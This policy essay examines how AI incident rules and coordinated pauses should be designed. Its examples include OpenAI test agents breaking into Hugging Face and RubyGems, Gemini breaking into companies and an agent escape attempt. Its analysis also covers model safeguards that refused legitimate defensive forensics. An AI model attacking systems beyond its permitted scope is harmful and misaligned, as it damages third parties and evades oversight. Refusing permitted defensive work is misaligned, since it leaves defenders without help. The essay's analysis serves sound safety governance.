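Incident rules in Europe and California may have required OpenAI to tell officials about the incident, but they don't require a company to stop a test or inform the public. The most useful responses came from organisations with evidence about their own systems.

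### Safeguards that shut out the defenders

Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading AI models that companies host and sell access to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

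The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but it does not regard the episode as an argument against safeguards.

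The evidence covers only one provider, although the first account refers to "providers". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions a similar experience on the writer's own team. It is plausible that other companies' models would have refused too, but nobody has shown it for this attack.

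Providers' safeguards are likely to fail together because the warning sign is in the material being investigated. If each safeguard reacts to working attack code, they will all block the same investigations, just as labs that share a test can all miss the same danger. Investigators blocked by one provider then won't get help by trying a second or third.

Even a low error rate can disrupt a long investigation. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests, the chance that 100 requests all get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Investigators can work around a few refusals, but each leaves a gap in their reconstruction of the attack. The true rate for this kind of work is probably higher than 5%. A security specialist quoted by SecurityBrief put Anthropic's reported rate for Fable 5 at about 5%, but had found many more refusals when testing ordinary defensive requests.

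A safeguard that treats attackers and defenders alike can end up restricting only the defenders, because attackers may not be subject to it. They can use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards because the test required it.

Providers have responded mainly by making exceptions for users they trust. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models' hacking capabilities, and it has encouraged others to apply. Under this approach, providers judge the user instead of the material. It works best for organisations that apply before an attack, which small companies may not think to do. Anyone who stole an approved user's login would also gain the extra access.

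Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. It has also revised Fable's biology safeguards, which had blocked many legitimate users, but this doesn't help cybersecurity users. On 1 July, shortly before the attack, it added a new cybersecurity filter to Fable that it expected to block more harmless requests. Nobody has established that this filter caused the refusals Hugging Face encountered, and it can't fully explain them, because Opus refused too.

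### How a uniform incident rule could add to the harm

No current rule requires every lab to suspend its services after a serious incident. Such a rule could backfire in several ways, though it would appeal to anyone who thinks OpenAI should have stopped in June.

The most direct is that users would look for substitutes. Let h be the expected harm from each user of a suspended service, a the harm from each user of the substitute, and m the share of users who switch. Suspension reduces harm only if

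m × a < h.

If the substitute is three times as risky as the suspended service, the suspension does more harm than good once more than a third of users switch. When one provider suspends its service, most users can move to another with similar safeguards, so the substitute is about as risky as the original and total harm is unlikely to rise. When every provider suspends at once, the remaining substitutes are mostly models with weaker safeguards or none, so a rule that is safe for one company to follow could be dangerous if all of them follow it.

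Some of those users would be defending against attacks. Hugging Face used AI both to spot the intrusion and to analyse it. A company that relied on a rented model for this would lose part of its security when an attack was most likely to be under way. But if the suspended model is itself attacking people, as OpenAI's was, then h is very large and stopping the model is plainly right. This is a reason to aim a suspension at the model or activity that caused the harm.

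Many reports arriving at once can also hide the most urgent one. Suppose ten labs each send officials 60 reports in the week after an incident, and one of the 600 describes an attack still in progress. If officials can read 30 a day in random order, they will need 20 days to read them all and, on average, about ten to reach the urgent one. The attack could be over by then, as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face lasted less than three days.

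Labs have already had this kind of trouble internally. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in spring 2026, automated checks flagged faulty training tasks faster than staff could deal with them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for repair. OpenAI's staff had far fewer alarms to deal with on 27 June and still misjudged an important one. Sorting reports by severity would therefore help only if someone could recognise a severe one.

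Firms might also keep quiet to avoid the response. If reporting leads to a suspension that costs S, and a firm caught hiding an incident would lose F, a firm that cares only about money reports when

q × F > S,

where q is the chance of being caught. With a suspension costing $5 million and a loss of $20 million if caught, it would hide any incident that it thought had less than a 25% chance of coming out. Making the automatic response harsher raises S, and so makes silence more attractive unless the chance or cost of being caught rises too.

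Google's conduct shows that firms can keep quiet even without that threat. It knew by July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests in May, but said nothing in public until The Wall Street Journal asked. According to Willison, Google explained that the model had stopped each time it identified the target as real, and had done no harm. That may be a reasonable standard for deciding what to disclose, but Google chose it for itself. In September, independent researchers also published evidence that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

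Hugging Face has called for mandatory disclosure of records of agents' actions, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Disclosure would make incidents harder to hide, but it would also create more material to review.

### When should an incident concern other governments?

An AI accident can cross borders within minutes, so governments need a way to decide which accidents to raise with each other. Too low a threshold would flood them with reports, while too high a threshold would leave other countries exposed to a danger someone already understood.

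Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It argues that neither companies nor governments have an agreed standard for reacting to a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale based on four questions:

- How far does the technique take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
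- How little effort does it take to use?
- How easily can other people find it?

The first two questions measure the damage and the other two measure how soon it might arrive. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that is already crippling power grids or banks. A graded scale should prevent panic over minor findings. But if every provider adopted it and tightened its filters on the same day, defenders could lose access to all their rented models at once, so the scale needs exceptions for them. OpenAI is developing its own severity levels for misbehaving models, with a set response to each.

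Public health has an older test for escalation. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must notify the organisation of an event if it judges that the event meets at least two of four criteria: being serious, being unusual or unexpected, being likely to spread to other countries, and being likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. The country must report within 24 hours of assessing the event.

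The Hugging Face break-in would have met the test of being unusual, since OpenAI called it unprecedented. Its seriousness is harder to judge. The agents reached deep into Hugging Face's systems, but the company found no tampering with its public models and data. Officials could reasonably have disagreed about whether to raise it abroad.

The health rules also show how a response can punish the country that reported the problem. South Africa announced the discovery of the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. The South African government complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting new variants. A government that expected other countries to block its AI companies after it reported an incident would have a similar reason to delay reporting.

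### The vaccine suspensions of March 2021

In March 2021, European governments reacted to reports of blood clots after AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. Their responses were much closer to a chain reaction than those of the AI labs:

- **7 March:** Austria stopped using one batch after a recipient died.
- **11 March:** Denmark suspended the vaccine entirely, and Norway and Iceland did so the same day.
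- **14 March:** Ireland and the Netherlands followed.
- **15 March:** Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspended it within hours of one another.

No European rule required this. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, had advised on 11 March that vaccination could continue while it investigated. Britain kept using the vaccine.

Some governments had strong evidence of their own. Germany's regulator had counted seven cases of a rare brain clot among about 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would have expected about one. Italy's decision depended more on what its neighbours had done. Nicola Magrini, head of the Italian medicines agency, called it a political choice and pointed to the suspensions in Germany and France. Once several large countries had suspended the vaccine, a government that kept using it would have taken the blame for any further death.

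The European agency concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and Germany, France and Italy resumed using it the next day. But in April the agency listed unusual clots as a very rare side effect, and Denmark permanently stopped using the vaccine.

Public trust in this vaccine fell sharply. In a YouGov survey published on 22 March, 61% of French respondents thought it unsafe, up 18 percentage points in about a month. In Germany the figure was 55%, up 15 points. The survey doesn't show how much of the change came from the suspensions and how much from the clots themselves, which were in the news everywhere. Confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines hardly changed.

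General willingness to be vaccinated held up better. Sønderskov, Dinesen and Østergaard (2021), in *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine*, surveyed Danes before and after their country's suspension and found that willingness was sustained. Denmark has unusually high trust in its authorities, so the result may not apply elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a joint suspension doesn't have to destroy confidence in everything related to the suspended product. People had other vaccines to turn to, and the suspension may have reassured some of them that officials were monitoring safety.

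The comparison suggests that governments can all stop at once without a uniform rule if they watch one another and fear blame. A trusted body that answers quickly can end the episode, as the European agency did within days. No body has comparable authority over all AI labs and governments.

### Has a rule amplified an AI incident yet?

The closest example of this came a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case produce code that exploited a flaw. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing either model. Anthropic complained in a statement at the time, quoted by Willison, that the order gave no details of the security concern.

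The order restricted only foreigners, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Americans lost access too, including the trusted organisations that were using Mythos to find and repair flaws. Some of these organisations regained access on 26 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the order took tools away from defenders but barely reduced attackers' abilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, although it says government researchers agreed its safeguards were very strong. No one has measured what defenders lost in those weeks.

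The order forced an overreaction, at least by Anthropic's account, but it applied only to that company's two newest models, so it was not a shared trigger. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to a rival, and no other lab had to do anything.

Without any rule requiring it, OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym test on 20 July, Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the 23rd, and AISI stopped related tests on the 28th. Each had found a problem in its own tests and decided independently, though another lab's news prompted Anthropic's decision. The three are among the organisations best able to measure models' hacking abilities, and they interrupted that work just as OpenAI was trying to establish how dangerous its new Astra model was. The gap could have been harmful if a lab had released a powerful model without testing it properly, but OpenAI held Astra back.

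The halts also ended without a rush to resume testing. Anthropic restarted its internal tests once it had added software that blocks an escape attempt and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to seal their environments, confirm that each task was solvable and watch runs as they happened. These conditions apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, so a fault in them could spread to all of those organisations. But they also fix the weakness that Irregular's mistake had created for four labs.

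No AI incident is yet known to have grown worse because a shared rule made many actors respond alike. The opposite failure, responding too little, is better documented. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July with only part of the problem fixed, and AISI opened a new test to the internet on 25 July, four days after the news from OpenAI.

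## When is it good for everyone to stop together?

A run on a fund does harm because everyone withdraws at once, and each investor would be safer if the others stayed. In a race between labs, the danger is that everyone keeps going. A lab that fears falling behind may skip tests it would run if its rivals were also taking their time. A signal that made every lab stop at once could then be the remedy, even though many actors would be responding to one signal in the same way, as they do in a run.

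### Two kinds of race

Suppose labs A and B are building similar models, and each must decide whether to pause for safety work. Each cell in the tables below shows the value of the outcome to A, then to B, counting both profits and the risk of a disaster. The numbers are invented.

| Assurance game | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

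Here each lab wants to do whatever the other does. Both would most like to pause together, but a lab will continue if it doubts that the other will pause. If lab A thinks that lab B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p to A and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). A should therefore pause if p is above two-thirds. A shared trigger, such as a certain test result, can make each lab confident enough to pause. Once both labs expect each other to pause at that result, neither gains by continuing.

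| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Continuing alone is now worth 5 instead of 3, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Each lab does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 2, although both would get 4 if they stopped. With only a shared trigger, each lab would know when its rival was about to stop but would still do better by continuing.

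A penalty of more than 1 for working during the pause turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which a lab does better to pause if its rival pauses. If the penalty is more than 2, the lab does better to pause whatever its rival does.

It is unclear whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes the first, gloomier view. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, which fits an assurance game better. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to write that, since it gains most when its rivals stop.

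Past behaviour doesn't settle the question either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused. He points out that no lab could be confident that the others would follow. That doubt would have been enough to keep the labs from pausing in either game.

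### Cooperation near an uncertain danger line

The threat of disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, an argument the economist Scott Barrett developed for climate treaties. If countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies, and crossing it would do enough damage, each has reason to do its share as long as the others do theirs, so the threat itself enforces the agreement.

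Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per person. Others knew only that it lay in a range centred on 150.

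An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w, one more chip raises the chance of safety by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the buyer. A selfish player whose group is on course for safety will therefore buy the last chips only if

15 / w ≥ 0.95, or w ≤ 15.8.

Cooperation should therefore survive a range 10 chips wide but not one 20 chips wide. The results came close to this prediction:

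| Threshold | Width of range | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that uncertainty about where the threshold was had this effect, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation was lowest when players did not even know the odds for each possible threshold.

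In later experiments, however, Hurlstone, White and Newell (*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 2025) gave groups better information about the threshold halfway through a ten-round game. Narrowing its possible range to within 10% of the expected value revived cooperation, though not reliably, while narrowing it to within 30% did not. They also note that, in earlier work, people contributed more when facing an uncertain threshold than no threshold.

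The same team then ran a larger experiment with 750 people, described by Hurlstone, White and Newell in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Uncertainty made no significant difference when reaching the threshold took about half of the players' money, but it lowered contributions when reaching it took three-quarters. People may therefore cooperate under uncertainty if safety is cheap enough.

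AI labs face something like the hardest version of the game. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe, or even how likely each level of capability is to cause one, and a long pause would be expensive. The 100–200 groups also kept few of their pledges, which is a reason to discount what labs promise one another.

A rule can set a clear threshold where there is no clear natural one, but breaking it would not bring an automatic penalty. In the experiment, students lost €15 whenever their group fell short, whereas someone would have to impose a penalty on a lab that ignored a trigger. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly conclude that, on climate, countries need some means of enforcement where uncertainty is large, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

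### The cost of vague or varied triggers

The lesson of these experiments differs from that of the money market funds, where a visible line encouraged a run. Blurring a line can help when the harm comes from everyone responding at once. But when labs need to hold back together, a vague line lets each one believe, or pretend, that it hasn't reached it yet.

Varied triggers have a similar drawback. If A sets a stricter threshold than B, A will probably reach its threshold first and pause alone, which is its worst outcome in both tables. If A foresees this, it has a reason to loosen its threshold. Labs could use different tests without this problem if they all agreed to stop when any one lab found a danger.

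### Coordinated pausing

That is the idea behind a scheme published in September 2023 by two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
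4. During the pause, the developer and any outside helpers find out why the model failed and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes only once the models reach a safety threshold.

The pause would cover training, releasing new models and publishing related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use. Because this is so intrusive, Alaga and Schuett want only severe dangers to trigger a pause. They suggest making the test for restarting harder than the one that caused the pause.

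They describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who runs the tests | What holds labs to the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Labs or outsiders | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each lab |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | Contractual penalties | The labs together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all labs | Contracts that the auditor monitors | The auditor |
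| Law | An auditor | A regulator with power to fine | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett thought that the mutual auditor offered the best balance of benefit and feasibility in the near term, and that governments should eventually make pausing compulsory. They acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits.

The five-lab example used earlier for shared tests shows what the scheme would gain and lose. Suppose again that each test misses a dangerous model 10% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. If all five models are similar and any single alarm stops every lab, the choice of test matters a great deal:

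| Rule | All labs stop although the models are safe | No joint pause although the models are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests, one alarm stops all | 41% | 0.001% |
| Independent tests, two alarms stop all | 8% | 0.05% |
| One shared test | 10% | 10% |

With independent tests, stopping at the first alarm almost rules out a joint miss but causes many needless pauses. Waiting for a second alarm cuts needless pauses to 8%, and both joint misses and needless pauses are then rarer than with the shared test. Real tests share some errors, so the advantage would be smaller in practice. Waiting for a second alarm would also be dangerous if the first came from a model already causing harm.

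Alaga and Schuett raise several objections to their own scheme. A leading lab might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, or a trailing lab might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hope open testing and whistleblowers would deter this. To trigger a pause, a lab would also have to announce that its own model was dangerous, which should discourage some labs from cheating.

Other problems are harder to fix. A lab might train its models to pass the tests without making them safer. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so capabilities might keep advancing during the pause. Nobody has settled which models count as "similar". Frequent pauses without a visible disaster could lead the public to ignore later warnings. Labs that kept improving their methods during a pause could also advance suddenly when large training runs restarted.

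### The push to slow down in 2026

For almost three years after Alaga and Schuett's paper, calls for joint restraint came mostly from people outside the labs' leadership. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gathered signatures from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research if that became necessary, but it did not call for an immediate pause.

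John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. Such knowledge helps in an assurance game, where labs hold back only when they expect others to. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the lab Safe Superintelligence, cautioned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

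In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do with greater abilities. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

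His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, common standards and limits on speed among labs in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman also promised to bring in embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Agreeing that everyone should slow down is easy, so the endorsements are weaker evidence than an actual delay.

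In the November essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed a law combining risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole.

The speed limit would be a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a lab would not be allowed to use it to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

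Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would slow progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These effects are far larger than the few days the same forecasters expect from Anthropic's six-week training delay, during which research continues. A waiting period applies to every new model and delays the research itself. The estimates are medians of wide ranges. Those for the longer wait assume it begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

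A waiting period would also avoid some of the problems of a joint pause. Each lab's wait would start when it finished its own model, so labs would follow the same rule without all stopping or restarting on the same day. But a lab that ignored the rule would gain on those that obeyed it, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so the rule would still need enforcement.

### Would a joint pause be legal?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A promise among labs to stop developing and releasing models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

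Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, finds that the four versions of coordinated pausing carry different legal risks. A lab that pauses by its own choice runs little risk because it has agreed to nothing. An agreement between labs to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. A law requiring the pause would largely remove the problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

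The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement. Safety may not be a good defence to an antitrust claim. An American engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might be more sympathetic if the danger were catastrophic, but a lab that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

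Alaga and Schuett suggest that labs could make independent commitments without discussing them. That might work in an assurance game, where each lab wants to pause if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, independent commitments would lack the penalties that make pausing worthwhile.

Opinions differ on how much antitrust law limits coordination between AI labs. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, while Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debated whether agencies need to issue clearer guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the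 AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

Part of this disagreement comes from the vagueness of the word "coordination". Labs can hire evaluators and improve their own safeguards without agreeing to restrict what they sell. A binding agreement to stop carries the greatest legal risk, and labs in a prisoner's dilemma would need one. Felstead wants a narrow legal route for such agreements, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, and opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

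### Rivals outside the agreement

A pause among American labs would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and he estimates that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He writes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, American labs could not gain that much time by slowing down unless something also held back their Chinese rivals. He favours keeping American controls on chip exports partly for this reason.

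Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an international agreement is probably essential. This is a large part of his disagreement with Amodei. The American lead might be long enough for a few months of extra safety work, but if the work takes a decade, a purely American pause would end with the problem unsolved and the lead gone.

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett judged the worry about China overblown, partly because they thought Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. That reason is much weaker now that Chinese companies make strong open-weight models. Their other reasons, that pauses would be short and that export controls limit Chinese computing power, still have some force.

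Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. The two governments have taken a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting incidents.

### Checking compliance, and who benefits

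No lab will stay paused for long if it suspects that its rivals are cheating. Amodei would address this with the embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops. He compares them to supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to be too poorly paid to match the labs' staff, or to depend on money from the labs' investors. Evaluators also have to check that the model in use is the one they tested, and labs often update models after release.

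Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which he considers the current leader. The objection has some merit, because a pause tends to preserve the ranking that exists when it begins, and costly rules can keep out smaller competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

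Anthropic partly answered that dare by delaying training, which gave rivals time to gain ground. But six weeks is short, and critics who want more caution are not satisfied either. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic also pushes others to race by staying at the front to set a good example. A joint pause could still reduce the danger, since a rule that favours the company that proposed it can also protect everyone. But these criticisms are a good reason not to let that company decide when a pause begins and ends.

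### A test for acting together

A joint response is more likely to be useful if each additional actor who responds reduces the danger for the rest. In a fund run, each withdrawal increases the danger because it leaves less cash for the investors who stay.

For a training pause, the answer depends on what the remaining labs do. Suppose that six labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that would harm everyone. The overall risk is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. If labs pause one by one and the others carry on as before, the risk falls at every step:

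| Labs still working | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster | 47% | 41% | 34% | 27% | 19% | 10% | 0% |

But suppose the last lab is the least careful, takes over the others' customers, and speeds up until its own chance of causing a disaster reaches 50%. A pause by five labs would then leave everyone slightly worse off than no pause, while a pause by all six would still remove the danger while it lasted.

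Whether stopping together is good can therefore change as more actors join, and it has to be judged for the group that will actually respond. Pausing training may be dangerous when every developer but one stops. Suspending AI services after an incident can follow the opposite pattern, with the danger arising when the last provider also suspends and users turn to riskier models.

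## How should AI safety triggers be designed?

A suspension of AI services and a pause in training may therefore need opposite designs. The designers of a trigger have to judge whether it would help for many actors to respond at once, then choose how abruptly the response starts, what the trigger measures and how the response ends. Engineers faced similar choices when they found that a safety setting in German solar panels could cause a blackout.

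### Solar panels that switched off together

Europe's power grid runs at a frequency of about 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than people use, and falls when they supply too little. German rules from 2005 and 2006 required small generators, including rooftop solar panels, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This helped remove a surplus, and there was so little solar power at the time that it hardly mattered if all the panels stopped at once.

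Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, reports that by 2012 up to 14 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity could have switched off at the same moment, while the European grid could cope with a sudden loss of only 3 GW. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz during large grid failures in 2003 and 2006.

Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018), in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, simulated what could happen with the generators across Europe that still had such settings. In a sunny period with low demand, the loss of an export cable left the grid with a 2 GW power surplus. Nearly 6 GW of small generators then switched off, which turned the surplus into a shortage. The frequency fell, making other generators disconnect, and was below 49.5 Hz within 12 seconds of the fault. By then the automatic cut-offs affected nearly 17 GW, and operators could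 have contained the collapse only by cutting off power to whole areas.

Döring and colleagues chose severe conditions for this test. When they simulated the same fault in every hour of a typical year, the fault never switched off more than 0.65 GW, because the frequency rose high enough to trigger shutoffs only at night.

Germany began to change the settings of existing panels in 2012. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012) required inverters, which connect panels to the grid, to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, where possible. Those that could not do this received different cut-offs, for example from 50.3 to 51.0 Hz in steps of 0.1 Hz, spread evenly over the capacity in each region. If engineers had divided all 14 GW evenly among those eight settings,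 each step would have switched off 1.75 GW, well within the 3 GW limit.

Changing the solar systems was fairly cheap but slow. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German forum on grid technology, estimated the cost at €65–175 million. pv magazine (2014) reported that work on some 90,000 medium-sized systems ran late because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. The programme covered about 500,000 systems and took at least six years, according to Döring and colleagues. It reduced the German capacity still at risk to roughly the European target. But Döring and colleagues could not tell how the staggered systems would behave in a real disturbance, partly because the rules did not fix how quickly each had to react.

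Gradual reduction has a better record. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*, which reports the solar industry's view, mentions real cases in which gradual reduction helped steady the grid's frequency. New inverters across Europe have been required to use it since 2018.

The comparison with AI is limited because a lab, unlike an inverter that follows its setting, may try to avoid a threshold, lobby against it or act before it applies.

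### Cliff or gradual steps?

Most capability thresholds are cliffs, where the full response starts at a single point. They are built on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". A clear cliff lets outsiders easily check whether a lab has kept its promise.

But a sharp cutoff rewards small evasions. Suppose a model needs safeguards costing $10 million if it scores above 50 on a test of dangerous abilities. A lab whose model scores 51 could save the full $10 million by lowering the score two points, perhaps by testing less thoroughly. If the required spending instead rose evenly from nothing at 40 to $10 million at 60, the same two points would save only $1 million.

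Gradual steps don't suit every safeguard. Half-finished security may give little protection, since a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model. Gradual steps would also make it harder for rivals to see whether a lab had done enough, which matters if each lab will hold back only when the others do.

### Recent readings or longer averages?

A trigger based on the latest reading reacts quickly but may fire because of a fluke. An average over a longer period is steadier, as with the ten-year floor on margin. But market volatility goes up and down, while AI capability mostly rises, so an average of past capability is nearly always too low. If a model family's score rises by 10 points a month, the average of the last six monthly readings will be 25 points below the latest one.

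*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta's proposal to adapt Basel III, would use both averages and an immediate trigger. Averages over a few weeks to a few quarters would set the normal level of precaution, and controls would tighten at once if a model crossed a preset line in a test of dangerous abilities. The immediate trigger would catch sudden jumps, but it is another abrupt threshold and creates the same temptations.

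### Mehta's early warning and buffer system

The proposal covers models that labs use internally, which are often their most capable and least regulated. In the first of its two parts, labs, outside testers and researchers report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of misbehaviour to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes each report to a group of experts on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group agrees in advance how it will respond.

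The second part sets "safety buffers", meaning extra testing, audits and limits on a model's use. Three metrics determine their size. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued goals its developers did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach, the share of users and systems it could affect, compared with the most widely used model.

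Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time that experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses:

CRTH = sum of (h × ι × α) over all testers.

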